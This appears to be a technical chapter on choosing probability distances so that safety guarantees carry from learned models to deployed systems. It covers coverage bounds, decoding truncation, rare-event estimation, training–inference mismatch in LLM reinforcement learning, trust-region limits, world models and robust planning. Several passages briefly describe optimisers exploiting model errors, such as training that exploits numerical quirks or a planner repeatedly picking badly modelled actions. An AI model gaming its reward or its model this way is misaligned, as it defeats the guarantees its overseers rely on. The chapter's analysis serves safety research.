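Chen and co-authors study a quantity that training controls better than KL. The coverage profile of Q at level N is the probability, under P, of drawing a response that Q underrates by a factor of at least N:

Cov_N = P-probability that P(x)/Q(x) ≥ N.

In best-of-N sampling, if a good response is N times too rare under Q, N draws from Q may not produce it. Chen and colleagues prove that the reward best-of-N loses, compared with a good target policy, is of the same order as the target's coverage profile at level N.

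A small forward KL ensures good coverage, since for N > e,

Cov_N ≤ KL(P‖Q)/ln(N/e).

To prove this, we split KL, the average of ln(P/Q) under P, into two parts. Responses that Q underrates by a factor of N or more contribute at least Cov_N × ln N. The other responses have total probability 1 − Cov_N under P and at most 1 under Q, so they contribute at least (1 − Cov_N) × ln(1 − Cov_N), which is at least −Cov_N. Adding the two parts gives KL ≥ Cov_N × (ln N − 1).

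With a KL of 1 nat, the model underrates at most 17% of P's responses by a factor of 1,000. With the 100 nats of the earlier text, the bound gives no information until N exceeds about 10⁴⁴. This suggests that KL is a poor guide to long outputs, and experiments support that. Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task with outputs of three lengths. At the end of training, KL was proportional to output length, while coverage did not depend on it. During training, KL improved steadily while coverage sometimes got worse, and for large N coverage better predicted whether any of N attempts would succeed.

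A coin that rarely lands heads shows how forward KL differs from the coverage profile. Suppose heads has probability 0.0001 and the training data contain 10,000 tosses. With probability 37% the data contain no heads, and the best-fitting model gives heads probability zero, which makes forward KL infinite. Since this can happen at any sample size, the expected KL is infinite too. But the coverage profile is at most 0.0001 at every level N, because the model misses only an outcome with that probability.

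Their main theorem extends this to general models, if the model class contains P. If a model underestimates the probability of some share of the training examples by a factor of N or more, each of these examples lowers its log-likelihood by about ln N, so it can't be the best fit unless the share is small. The resulting bound on coverage does not depend explicitly on output length. The theorem applies to the best-fitting model, and stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, can do worse. In one example where it makes a single pass through the data, its coverage error grows with output length, and rescaling the gradients removes this dependence.

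Good coverage helps capability, but a model with good coverage can still omit a safety-critical failure. In the two-state chain that is certain to fail eventually, the model that leaves out the failure has a coverage profile of only 0.0001 per step.

### Probability that the model adds

Coverage also does not measure the opposite error, the one that optimisation amplifies. A model that puts probability 0.001 on a forbidden output and otherwise follows P has a coverage profile of zero for every N ≥ 2.

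To describe this error, define the surplus at level N as the probability, under Q, of outputs that Q overrates by a factor of at least N. In the example it is 0.001 at every level. Forward KL limits the surplus too:

surplus ≤ KL(P‖Q)/(1 − (1 + ln N)/N).

As in the proof of Pinsker's inequality, the proof reduces each distribution to two outcomes, according to whether the model overrates the output by a factor of at least N. This reduction cannot increase the KL. If the model Q gives the overrated outputs a total probability of s, then the target distribution P gives them at most s/N, and the forward KL is at least s × (1 − (1 + ln N)/N). For N = 10, s is at most 1.5 times the KL. A model with a forward KL of 0.001 nats therefore assigns at most 0.0015 of its probability to outputs that it overrates at least tenfold.

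Training limits how much surplus probability a model puts on text that people don't write, but not where that surplus lies. It favours surplus over omission, because putting a little probability on nonsense barely increases the training loss, whereas giving zero probability to something that people do write makes the loss infinite. A well-trained model should therefore keep a little probability on a great many things.

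*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes how a language model's output can derail after it generates a rare token. Language has so many rare words that a model has to give some probability to a large number of rare tokens. When it generates one, that token becomes part of the text it continues, and the next tokens become much more random. Predictions after rare actions have the same weakness.

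More data helps slowly, because larger datasets bring in new rare items that appear just once. Suppose that the i-th most common item has probability proportional to i^(−1.1), and that a model copies the frequencies in its data. The probability that the model produces an item it has seen only once is then roughly proportional to n^(−0.09), where n is the amount of data, so halving this probability takes about 2,000 times as much data.

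### Decoding rules

Developers often remove the least likely tokens when they generate text. A common rule, top-p sampling, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.95, sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the probabilities of the tokens it kept. Developers don't need to measure this error, unlike the others in this section, because they chose the rule and can calculate its effect exactly.

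For one token, the TV between the original and the truncated distribution is at most 0.05. The KL of the truncated distribution from the original is at most 0.051 nats, while the KL in the other direction is infinite whenever the rule removes anything. Truncation makes no token more than 1/0.95 (about 1.053) times as likely. A base model that omits an action makes the same kind of error, which only slightly weakens guarantees based on a cap on the likelihood ratio.

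Over a long output, however, these factors multiply. A text of 100 tokens can become up to 1.053¹⁰⁰, or about 170, times as likely as before, and the TV between the distributions over whole texts can reach 0.99. The probability of a harmful text of this length can rise from 10⁻⁹ under the original model to 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ if the cut keeps all of its tokens, but it falls to zero if the cut removes any of them. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, can raise a token's probability much more in a single step. If the most likely of 50,000 tokens has a probability of 0.01, greedy decoding makes it 100 times as likely.

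Truncation can also remove behavior that makes the system safer. Suppose the trusted source stops to ask for help 3% of the time, and the model has learned this correctly. Truncation with a threshold of 0.95 may remove the request for help. This is an error of only 0.03 in TV, and it barely affects the cap on the ratio. Only the KL of the original from the truncated distribution clearly shows the loss, because it is infinite.

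### Measuring rare outputs

Whether a model has a dangerous surplus depends on probabilities that are too small to measure by ordinary sampling. For an output with probability 10⁻⁴, developers need about 10,000 samples to see it once and about a million to estimate its probability to within 10%. But if a model gives a billion responses a day and each has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster, the probability of at least one disaster on a given day is 63%.

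Three methods from 2026 reduce the number of samples needed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the probability that a model responds harmfully to a given query. It adjusts the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that produces harmful outputs more often, then samples from that version. It weights each harmful output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. With 500 samples, it can estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. This kind of estimate can be too low if the unsafe version rarely produces some type of harm that the original does produce, which is a coverage problem.

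*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) aims to estimate probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. Its method breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones, defined by rising levels of a score, and multiplies their conditional probabilities. For example, nine steps with a probability of 0.1 each give 10⁻⁹, and a moderate number of samples is enough to estimate each step. The paper also finds that an earlier method tends to overestimate rare events. That method treats the model's activations as independent after a transformation that only makes them uncorrelated. Overestimating a danger is safer than underestimating it, but it could lead developers to reject a model that is good enough.

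*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) fixes a distribution over prompts and estimates how often a prompt drawn from it leads to severe behaviour. It covers ten open models as well as proprietary ones that outsiders can reach only through an interface. Its estimates agreed closely with direct sampling where direct sampling was possible. The paper does not claim that they are accurate for much smaller probabilities, which are the ones developers most need the method to estimate.

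All three methods estimate the probability of an event under Q alone. This is enough if the trusted source would never cause the event. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 raises a measured probability of 10⁻⁴ to at most 0.01. But if the trusted source sometimes causes the event, a bound on Q/P also requires the event's probability under P. When P is human behaviour, no one can compute that probability or sample from P a million times under controlled conditions. The methods also need someone to define the harm in advance, and an optimiser might exploit a surplus on some output that no evaluator thought of.

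### Two engines with the same weights

Reinforcement learning for language models is one setting where researchers can compute both distributions and so measure the likelihood ratio token by token. It usually uses two pieces of software, an inference engine that generates responses quickly and a training engine that calculates gradients. Both load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders and round them differently, so they give slightly different probabilities to the same token. Researchers call this training–inference mismatch. It matters for safety whenever developers establish a property with one engine and deploy the model on another.

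Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measure the mismatch in log-odds, where the odds of a token with probability p are p/(1 − p). If the training engine gives a sampled token probability p and the inference engine gives it q, the displacement ε is the logarithm of the first engine's odds minus that of the second. The likelihood ratio then follows exactly:

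p/q = p + (1 − p) × e^ε.

They compared a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks. Each measurement covered about 12 million tokens.

| Size of the displacement ε | Dense model | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Exceeded by one token in 1,000 | 0.69 | 2.04 |
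| Share of tokens above 1 | 0.028% | 1.13% |
| Largest value | 2.13 | 19.38 |

The mixture of experts has the heavier tail partly because choosing a subnetwork is an all-or-nothing decision, so a rounding error can send a token to a different subnetwork. The two engines chose the same subnetworks in all 24 layers at only 8% of 6,000 sampled positions. Errors were larger where the engines disagreed in more layers. Even where they agreed in all 24, the errors in individual token scores were about three times as large as in the dense model. Yu and co-authors suggest that disagreements earlier in the text may carry over to these positions.

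The displacement hardly depends on how confident the model is. In the mixture of experts, its typical size varied by a factor of only 1.8 while the model's uncertainty, 1 − p, ranged over nearly six orders of magnitude. The typical size of the log-ratio varied by a factor of 320,000 over the same range. The reason can be seen from the formula, which gives the following results for a displacement of 1.

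| Probability in the training engine | Probability in the inference engine | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0037 | 2.70 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 1.86 | 0.23 |
| 0.999 | 0.9973 | 1.002 | 0.002 |

Likelihood-ratio guarantees can handle errors that are bounded displacements. If ε never exceeds c in size, no token's probability differs by more than a factor of e^c, so a rare token stays rare. On the dense model, the factor was at most e^2.13, or 8.4, for every sampled token. Over a long text, the errors accumulate but partly cancel. If each token's log-ratio were off independently by about 0.1, the log-ratio of a 1,000-token text would typically be off by about 3, a factor of around 20. The real figure should be smaller, because the model is very confident about most tokens.

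The tail is a serious problem for a mixture of experts. Yu and co-authors scored about 510,000 tokens with both engines after reinforcement learning. The average of e^ε was 7.07, but the average of its square was 9.2 million. Dividing the second average by the first shows that e^ε was at least 1.3 million for some token, which alone supplied over a third of the first average. Another half a million tokens might therefore give very different averages, so these figures show that the tail is heavy but don't measure it precisely.

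The factor 1 − p in the formula reduces the effect of the ratio, whose average square was about 23. If the tokens had come from the inference engine with the same weights, the average chi-squared divergence would be about 22 per token. They came from an earlier snapshot of the model, so this figure is only approximate. Two copies of the same model can thus be far apart in chi-squared while agreeing closely on almost every token. The dense model's figures come from a version without this reinforcement learning, so it isn't clear how much of the difference is due to architecture and how much to training.

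These measurements leave out most of the vocabulary because they cover only the tokens that the model sampled and, in the smaller experiment, the 256 most likely tokens at each position. A forbidden token with probability 10⁻¹² would appear in neither group, so the data do not show whether its displacement is also small.

### When a small average error ruins training

An error that is tiny on average can still have large effects. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports a small average gap between the training and inference engines in every training batch, with a few extreme tokens where the gap is close to 1. The text describes this as a gap in probabilities, which would mean the engines disagree almost completely about those tokens, but the figure's caption describes it as a gap in log-probabilities, where a gap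 of 1 means the two probabilities differ by a factor of only 2.7.

To find out whether the mismatch matters, the researchers built an inference engine whose probabilities match the training engine's to the last bit. They trained a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters twice, once with this exact engine and once with a standard one, so that the mismatch was the only difference between the runs. With the standard engine, the reward on the training problems rose to 0.574 and then, after step 280, fell to 0.255. With the exact engine, it reached 0.753. On competition mathematics problems that the model had not trained on, the final score was 0.067 with the standard engine and 0.534 with the exact one.

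The average KL did not always reveal problems in training. In experiments with a smaller model, one standard way of handling the old probabilities kept the estimated KL between successive policies close to the exact engine's for the first 700 steps, although the reward was already falling. The researchers suspect that, in another variant, training exploits numerical quirks of the training engine that do not carry over to the engine that generates the text. This would resemble the planner that picks actions whose value its model overestimates.

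### Limiting updates by ratio or by total variation

The usual safeguard in this kind of training is a limit on the likelihood ratio. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard training algorithm, divides the new probability of each sampled token by the old one, and stops pushing the probability further once this ratio leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou et al., 2026) argues that the ratio is the wrong measure of distance for a large vocabulary. If a token's probability rises from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³, the ratio is 100 and PPO clips the change, although only about 0.001 of the probability has moved. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 0.19 of the probability, but PPO does not clip it because the ratio, 0.81, is within the range.

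The mismatch between engines makes this worse. In the paper's measurements on another mixture-of-experts model, the ratio varied widely for rare tokens while TV stayed stable, as the table for a displacement of 1 suggests. PPO may therefore clip rare tokens because of numerical noise alone.

Qi and colleagues replace the ratio with an estimate of TV or KL. The simplest version uses only the change in the sampled token's probability, which can never exceed the TV of the whole distribution. They first tested it on 1,460 mathematics problems that the starting model could already solve, so a stable method should approach a perfect score. Their method came close to a perfect score, whereas methods without a limit collapsed. A method that measured its limit from probabilities recalculated by the training engine, instead of those that had generated the text, also collapsed.

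The collapse came from at most 0.5% of the updates, those that lowered a token's probability by more than 0.5 after a badly scored response. Blocking only these updates was enough to stabilise training. In five larger experiments, models learned faster and reached higher final scores with the TV and KL limits than with ratio clipping.

These results fit the theory, because the method's guarantee concerns the expected value of a bounded reward. Qi and colleagues prove that the true improvement falls short of the algorithm's estimate by at most 4 times the largest possible reward times the TV error summed over the response's tokens. Expected values of bounded quantities are continuous under TV, so TV is the right distance for this guarantee.

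A limit on total variation (TV) distance is the wrong choice for a guarantee about rare harms. Suppose the first token of a dangerous command rises in probability from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³. The command itself may also become a hundred times as likely. PPO's clipping would resist this change, but a TV limit of 0.01 per token would let the token become about 1,000 times as likely. Developers who replace clipping with a TV limit to make training more stable may therefore weaken a safeguard against rare outputs, even if nobody designed clipping for that purpose.

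Yu and colleagues agree that a fixed limit on the ratio mainly restricts uncertain tokens, but they correct for the mismatch differently, by capping the displacement itself. This gives a tighter limit on the ratio when the model is confident. With this cap, average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 31.0% to 34.8% for one mixture-of-experts model, and by 1.3 and 1.6 percentage points for two others.

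### World models with displaced predictions

A typical error in models of physical systems is to predict a state slightly displaced from the true one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learn A Flexible Exploration Model for Parameterized Action Markov Decision Processes*, give an example in which the true and predicted next states are uniformly distributed over two separate intervals of the same length. As with the vehicle, only W1 reflects how close together the two distributions are. The example is constructed and does not measure how far real models' predictions are displaced.

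Ordinary tests measure something close to W1. If a model predicts a single next state, the W1 distance between that prediction and the true distribution equals the average distance between the prediction and the actual next state. The mean absolute error on new recordings therefore estimates the average W1 error over the states and actions in those recordings. Part of this error comes from the system's natural randomness, which no single prediction can match.

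The displacement can grow as the model predicts further ahead. Suppose the W1 error of one step is at most w for every state and action, and moving the current state by one unit moves the next-state distribution by at most L. After H steps, the error is then at most

w × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)).

Wang and colleagues use a bound of this form. Over ten steps, the factor is 10 if L = 1 and 113 if L = 1.5. They design a training loss based on W1 and conclude that developers must also limit L.

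A planning guarantee depends on the largest error over all states and actions, which an average over recordings does not measure. Suppose a model of a robot arm is off by 1 mm on average over the recorded movements, but by 10 cm for one movement in a thousand. That movement adds only 0.1 mm to the average, so the error is easy to miss. If the error makes the movement look better than it is, a planner may choose it every time.

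## Choosing a distance that fits the guarantee and the error

Any argument that carries a guarantee from a proof to a running system needs three premises:

- The guarantee is continuous in some distance d, with a known modulus ω.
- Training or testing shows that the error, measured in d, is at most δ.
- That bound still holds in the situations that the deployed agent brings about.

If all three premises hold, the danger in operation is at most the danger in the proof plus ω(δ). For the vehicle that stops a millimetre past the line, the continuity premise fails when d is the Wasserstein distance W1, and switching to total variation leaves no useful δ. The last premise fails for the robot arm because its planner keeps choosing the one movement that is badly modelled.

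With a stronger distance, a guarantee is more likely to be continuous, but a small error is harder to achieve. Suppose d′ is at least as large as d for every pair of distributions. Any guarantee continuous in d is then continuous in d′ with the same modulus, and some guarantees are continuous only in d′. But the error in d′ is also at least as large, and data that bound the error in d may give no bound in d′. Designers should therefore start with the weakest distance in which the guarantee is continuous. They have reason to use a stronger one if it gives a much better rate. For rare forbidden outputs, for example, a cap on the likelihood ratio gives a far tighter bound than a small TV error does.

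### Deriving the distance from the guarantee

Many guarantees, including bounds on probabilities and on expected harm, are statements about averages. Designers can collect the functions whose averages the guarantee uses into a class F and measure the largest error over that class:

d_F(P, Q) = the largest value of |E_P[f] − E_Q[f]| over all f in F.

The distance d_F is the largest difference between two distributions' averages of any function in F, and is called an integral probability metric. The guarantee is continuous in d_F because none of these averages can change by more than d_F. If F contains all functions that change by at most one unit per unit of distance, d_F is W1. If F contains the indicators of all events, d_F is TV, so a designer who uses TV to protect a single event also requires the model's probabilities to be accurate for every other event.

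Suppose the vehicle's designers care only about how far it overshoots, and nobody has decided where the line will be. The class F then needs to contain only the events "stops past t", for every position t. *Integral Probability Metrics* lists the resulting distance, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. A million recorded stops are still at a TV of 1 from the smooth distribution that produced them. But by the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, with 95% confidence their Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance from it is at most 0.0014, so the recorded crossing frequency is within 0.0014 of the true probability wherever the line is placed.

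The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance also bounds the error in averages of functions outside F. If a cost rises and falls by a total of V over the range of positions, its average changes by at most V times this distance. A cost that climbs from 0 to 500 euros and then stays flat has V = 500, so the error in its average is at most 68 cents.

However, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, like TV, is 1 for the vehicle that always stops a millimetre too far. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance suits errors from sampling and W1 suits displacement, so the choice depends on the error as well as the guarantee.

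At the other extreme, F can contain just one harm function. The distance is then the change in expected harm, and bounding it means measuring the harm in reality. That is the best method for a fixed system whose harms are frequent enough to measure. It doesn't work for very rare harms. It also doesn't work for a planner, because each new policy changes the function whose expectation has to be measured.

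Some guarantees are not about averages, such as a bound on the KL divergence from a trusted source or a proof that a feedback loop is stable. Designers can still look for the weakest distance that keeps these guarantees continuous, as control theorists did for feedback more than forty years ago.

### The gap metric in control theory

A control engineer designs a controller for a model of a machine and needs to know which errors in the model leave the real feedback loop stable. The obvious test is to give the model and the machine the same input and compare their outputs, but this is misleading when either is unstable. Take two systems in which the output y responds to the input u:

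dy/dt = 0.01y + u and dy/dt = −0.01y + u.

With no input, the left-hand system grows from 1 to about 22,000 in 1,000 seconds, while the other decays from 1 almost to zero. But the controller u = −y brings both to zero at nearly the same rate, so for feedback they are almost the same system.

Zames and El-Sakkary (1981), in *Unstable Systems and Feedback*, compare systems by their graphs. A system's graph is the set of all finite-energy input-output pairs the system allows, and the gap between two systems measures the angle between their graphs on a scale from 0 to 1. They show that feedback can tolerate exactly the errors that are small in the gap, and that every metric with this property is equivalent to the gap.

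*Feedback Control and the Arrow of Time* (Georgiou and Smith, 2008) sets out the exact results. Each stable loop has a margin b, and its controller stabilises every system within a given gap of the model if and only if that gap is below b. A sequence of models converges to the true system in the gap if and only if the same controller eventually stabilises them all and the closed-loop responses converge. A later version of the gap, the ν-gap, has the same properties and is easier to calculate. The ν-gap between the two systems above is 0.02, and the controller u = −y has a margin of about 0.71, so the loop could tolerate an error 35 times as large.

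Comparing systems only by their frequency responses is too weak to preserve a stability guarantee. Georgiou and Smith analyse a system equivalent to one that copies its input and adds a small unstable response of size ε. At every frequency, its response differs from that of a plain copy by at most ε. But a plain copy needs no controller, whereas the added response grows exponentially without one. The ν-gap between the two systems is 1. With ε = 0.01, the best controller for the unstable system has a margin of only about 0.0025.

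*The graph metric for unstable plants and robustness estimates for feedback stability* (Vidyasagar, 1984) defines a related metric and describes its topology as the weakest in which feedback stability is robust. *Linear feedback systems and the graph topology* (Cantoni and Vinnicombe, 2002) proves for general linear systems that the gap gives the coarsest topology in which both stability and performance are robust. Similarly, the adapted Wasserstein distance gives the coarsest topology in which optimal stopping is continuous.

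*Scaled Relative Graph Separation for Unbounded Nonlinear Systems* (2026) still uses this approach. It builds on a theorem that a nonlinear loop stays bounded if the directed gap from the model to the real system is below a margin calculated from the model. The directed gap measures the error in only one direction, which is all that safety needs. These theorems deal with continuity, but engineers must still bound the gap from data, and they can collect those data from an unstable machine only while a controller is already stabilizing it.

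### Errors in the places the agent visits

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) studies agents that train entirely inside a learned simulator. It starts from a formula for the difference between a policy's value in reality and in the simulator. At each state and action that the policy visits in reality, the gap is the simulator's estimate of future value averaged over the real next state, minus the same estimate averaged over the simulated next state. The total difference is γ times the discounted sum of these gaps.

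The functions that matter are therefore the simulator's value functions. If rewards lie between 0 and R, values lie between 0 and R/(1 − γ), and TV bounds each gap. W1 also bounds it if the expected value of the next state changes gradually enough. Both distances can still be stricter than the task requires. In one of the paper's examples, a television shows static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static has a large KL error but predicts the value of every policy perfectly.

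The formula averages over the policy's visits, while developers measure errors on recorded data. To connect the two, Dann and colleagues define a coverage constant κ. It is the smallest number such that no policy under consideration makes more than κ times as many discounted visits to any state and action as their share of the data. Then

value gap ≤ κ × γR/(1 − γ) × average TV error on the data,

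value gap ≤ κ × γL × average W1 error on the data,

where L is the most that the value function can change per unit of distance.

The discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), so κ is at least that large. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and an average TV error of 0.001, perfect coverage gives κ = 100 and a bound of 9.9 out of a possible 100. This equals the earlier bound based on the largest error over all states and actions. If a policy visits one state 1,000 times as often as it appears in the data, κ is 100,000 and the bound is 9,900. If the policy visits a state that is missing from the data, κ is infinite and, in the paper's words, "the guarantee is void".

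Apart from the factor 1/(1 − γ), κ is a cap on a likelihood ratio, so the quantilizer's method can bound it. If the data come from a base policy and the system chooses no whole plan more than 1/q times as often as that policy does, κ is at most 1/(q(1 − γ)). The cap has to apply to whole plans because caps on single steps multiply over the course of a plan.

Dann and colleagues also object to average error as a training target, because a model that is right 99% of the time can fail on the one transition an optimiser learns to exploit. They would rather train the simulator to minimise the largest value gap of any policy. To find where the simulator is inaccurate, they train a second agent in the real environment and reward it at each step with the simulator's W1 error. The largest value gap is at most γL times the highest total reward such an agent could earn.

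The theorem is an inequality in only one direction, since an error-seeking agent can find large errors that hardly affect value, so "duality" is too strong a name for it. The theorem also requires the best possible error-seeker. A trained one gives only a lower bound on the errors, so its failure to find larger ones doesn't certify that there are none. Since the agent explores the real environment, it may also cause the accidents that the guarantee is supposed to prevent.

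The experiments suggest that the method can improve simulators. In five simulated control tasks, the original data under-represented sensitive situations such as hard contacts with the ground. The new method cut prediction error in these situations by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with ordinary training. In the pendulum task, error in the sensitive situations fell from 0.178 to 0.081 while average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076, so choosing a simulator by average error would have meant choosing the worse one for planning. However, the new method had an advantage in the comparison because it could collect extra data where its errors were large and the baseline could not.

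In a second experiment, both methods collected a million steps. Policies trained only in the new method's simulators were close to optimal in all four tasks, while policies from the baseline's simulators failed in three. The methods differed in their loss function and in how they gathered data, so the results do not show how much the choice of W1 contributed.

### Planning against a ball of distributions

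A robust planner accounts for the error from the start by planning for the worst distribution within distance δ of the model. The worst-case danger over these distributions is the smallest bound that holds for all of them, so computing it gives the best possible ω(δ) for this model and guarantee.

*Pessimism Principle Can Be Effective* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) uses this to transfer policies to an environment from which there are no data. If the ball contains the true transition kernel, a policy's worst-case value is a lower bound on its real value. The policy with the highest worst-case value then falls short of the best policy by at most the largest difference between a policy's real and worst-case values.

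The theorem assumes that the designers know how large the ball must be. If they don't, Zhang and colleagues suggest a TV radius of 1, which is always large enough, and expect the resulting policy still to avoid severe consequences. This seems wrong, because a ball of radius 1 contains every distribution. Every action then has the same worst-case future, so the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. It would accept a small gain now even if the model predicted a catastrophe at the next step.

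The shape of the ball, as well as its size, determines which errors it includes. A ball defined by KL(candidate‖model) leaves out any failure to which the model gives zero probability, as it did for the safe-and-failed chain. A W1 ball of radius w allows an outcome at distance D from the model's prediction with probability up to w/D. With w = 0.01 m, that is 2% at half a metre and 0.1% at ten metres. This suits small displacements, but a gripper that drops a glass one metre in 5% of attempts contributes 0.05 m to W1, so the ball leaves it out. A ball that allows all the probability mass to move a little and a small part of it to move far, as with the error used earlier for conformal prediction, can include both the small displacements and the drops.

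Computational shortcuts can also change the ball. Lu and colleagues replace W1 with the Sinkhorn distance in their robust Q-learning, and note that their method fixes the support of every candidate in advance through a prior distribution. No distribution in the ball can then give probability to an outcome outside the prior's support, however close that outcome is to the model's prediction. The Sinkhorn distance from a distribution to itself is also not zero in general, so the ball cannot shrink to the model alone. If the model predicts a single point, the prior is uniform within a metre on either side, and the regularisation parameter is 0.01 m, their formula gives a minimum radius of 4.6 cm, below which the ball is empty.

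### Which topology infra-Bayesianism uses

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, object that most robust reinforcement learning assumes a ball around a central model and training data from that model, which requires a good simulator. They also criticize bounds that need a model to be accurate uniformly over all states, since realistic approximations often fail outside certain regions.

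The paper's own approach belongs to infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents that cannot represent their world exactly. A hypothesis can be any closed convex set of distributions, and the agent values an action by its worst-case expected reward over that set. For example, a robot might have precise probabilities for how objects move but only a wide set of possibilities for what people do.

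The basic theory uses weak convergence, so a hypothesis can approach the truth by staying accurate for longer and longer. *LBIT Proofs 6*, part of the theory's technical development, shows that its distance between hypotheses is equivalent to a Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from a member of either set to the nearest member of the other, measured with a close relative of W1.

If a harm changes by at most L per unit of distance, its worst-case averages under two hypotheses differ by at most L times the Hausdorff distance between the hypotheses, measured in W1. But the probability of a sharp event can still jump, as it does for single distributions, so a guarantee about "ever fails" still needs a time limit, and one about "stops past the line" still needs a margin.

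For their regret bounds, Appel and Kosoy measure learning error in a stronger distance, the Hellinger distance H. Since H² ≤ TV ≤ √2 × H, convergence in Hellinger is equivalent to convergence in TV. Under either distance, a millimetre's error in where the vehicle stops can count as a large error, but the theory can handle such displacements by widening the hypothesis to a set of distributions. For example, the hypothesis "the vehicle stops within a centimetre of the predicted point" contains the true distribution exactly, so its error is zero.

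Appel and Kosoy's distance from one set to another is one-sided, in that it is zero whenever the first set lies inside the second. In their example, the true hypothesis is that a slot machine pays at least 0.7 on average. The machine actually pays 0.8, and the learner keeps predicting 0.9. The distance is zero because the prediction is consistent with the hypothesis, even though it is too high. They therefore bound overestimates of reward separately.

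Both bounds average over the actions the agent actually chooses, so they need no coverage constant. With a million hypotheses and 10,000 rounds, the squared Hellinger errors sum to at most 17.5 with 95% confidence. The learner overestimates rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, by at most about 0.04 per round on average. But a bound on total loss can still allow one catastrophe, and the algorithm is too slow for large problems. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) notes that smoothed adversaries are a special case of this setting. Such adversaries can only choose distributions whose likelihood ratio to a fixed base distribution stays below a cap, so a ratio guarantee also fits the framework.

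### Guarantees, distances and repairs

In the table, P is the real or trusted distribution and Q is the learned one.

| Guarantee | Distances that suffice | Distances that fail | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forbidden event is unlikely | TV; KL in either direction | W1, weak convergence | A margin, or noise that has a density |
| Expected harm is low, and harm has a ceiling | TV; KL; W1 if harm changes gradually | W1 if harm jumps | Make the harm function gradual, or add noise |
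| Expected harm is low, and harm has no ceiling | W1 if harm grows no faster than distance; chi-squared if harm has finite variance under the trusted distribution | TV; KL if tails are heavy | A ceiling on harm, or a chi-squared penalty |
| Cost is at most a multiple of the trusted source's | Largest ratio Q/P | TV, forward KL | A pessimistic imitator as the base |
| The system never fails, over unlimited time | Ratio distance between kernels with the same possible transitions | TV, W1 and reverse KL per step | A time limit, discounting or recovery |
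| A plan is as good in reality as in the model | Largest TV over states and actions; largest W1 if costs and transitions change gradually | Average error on data the plan departs from | A limit on κ, or data from where the plan goes |
| A rule for when to stop works in reality | Adapted Wasserstein distance; TV between histories | W1 between histories | Noise, or grouping of similar histories |
| A prediction after a rare action is accurate | Two-sided likelihood ratio | TV and forward KL, unless tiny compared with the action's probability | More data on that action |
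| A linear feedback loop is stable | Gap, ν-gap | Difference in frequency response | A controller with a larger margin |

### A language model that plans with a learned simulator

Suppose a laboratory has a language model that writes plans for a robot arm, and a learned simulator that predicts the arm's path under each plan. The system ranks the plans by simulated performance, except that it puts any plan whose predicted path comes within 2 cm of a keep-out zone last. It then samples from the best tenth. If fewer than a tenth of the plans keep that clearance, the arm stays still. These numbers are invented. The trusted source is the laboratory's human operators, whose past plans supplied the training data for both models. The designers want two guarantees: that the system doesn't switch off the arm's force limiter, and that the arm stays out of the zone.

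The limiter is switched off by a text command. Closeness between commands means little, and the ranking might favour plans that switch the limiter off, so the appropriate measure in the table is the ratio Q/P. If operators switch the limiter off in one plan in a million, and the language model makes no plan more than 1.1 times as likely as the operators do, the system switches it off at most 11 times in a million. If the designers know only that the TV error is at most 0.001, the bound is 1%, about 900 times higher.

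The keep-out zone is defined by position, so W1 and a margin look suitable, but a bound based on the average error can be too weak to use. Suppose that on the operators' plans, the largest distance between the predicted and real paths averages 2 mm. The system may choose badly predicted plans 11 times as often as the operators did, so the average could rise to 22 mm. Dividing by the margin of 20 mm gives a probability bound of 1.1, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. Bounding how often large errors occur can give a stronger guarantee. If tests show that the distance exceeds 20 mm in at most one operator plan in 10,000, the same factor of 11 means that the arm enters the zone in at most 0.11% of the system's plans. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 recorded operator plans with no such error.

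Both results depend on the cap of 1.1, and ordinary training does not provide one. With only the TV bound, the limit for the keep-out zone is 1.1%. The designers can fix the limiter more simply by removing the command from the arm's interface, so that the language model's errors no longer matter there, but they can't do this for the zone.

The factor of 11 also assumes that the arm meets the same scenes as the operators did. After some weeks, the arm's own work may leave objects where no operator would have put them, and the designers would have to repeat the tests on those scenes. Even if the limit of 0.11% holds for every plan, the probability of entering the zone at least once can reach 67% over 1,000 independent plans, so the designers need entry to be harmless, for example because the force limiter stops the arm on contact.
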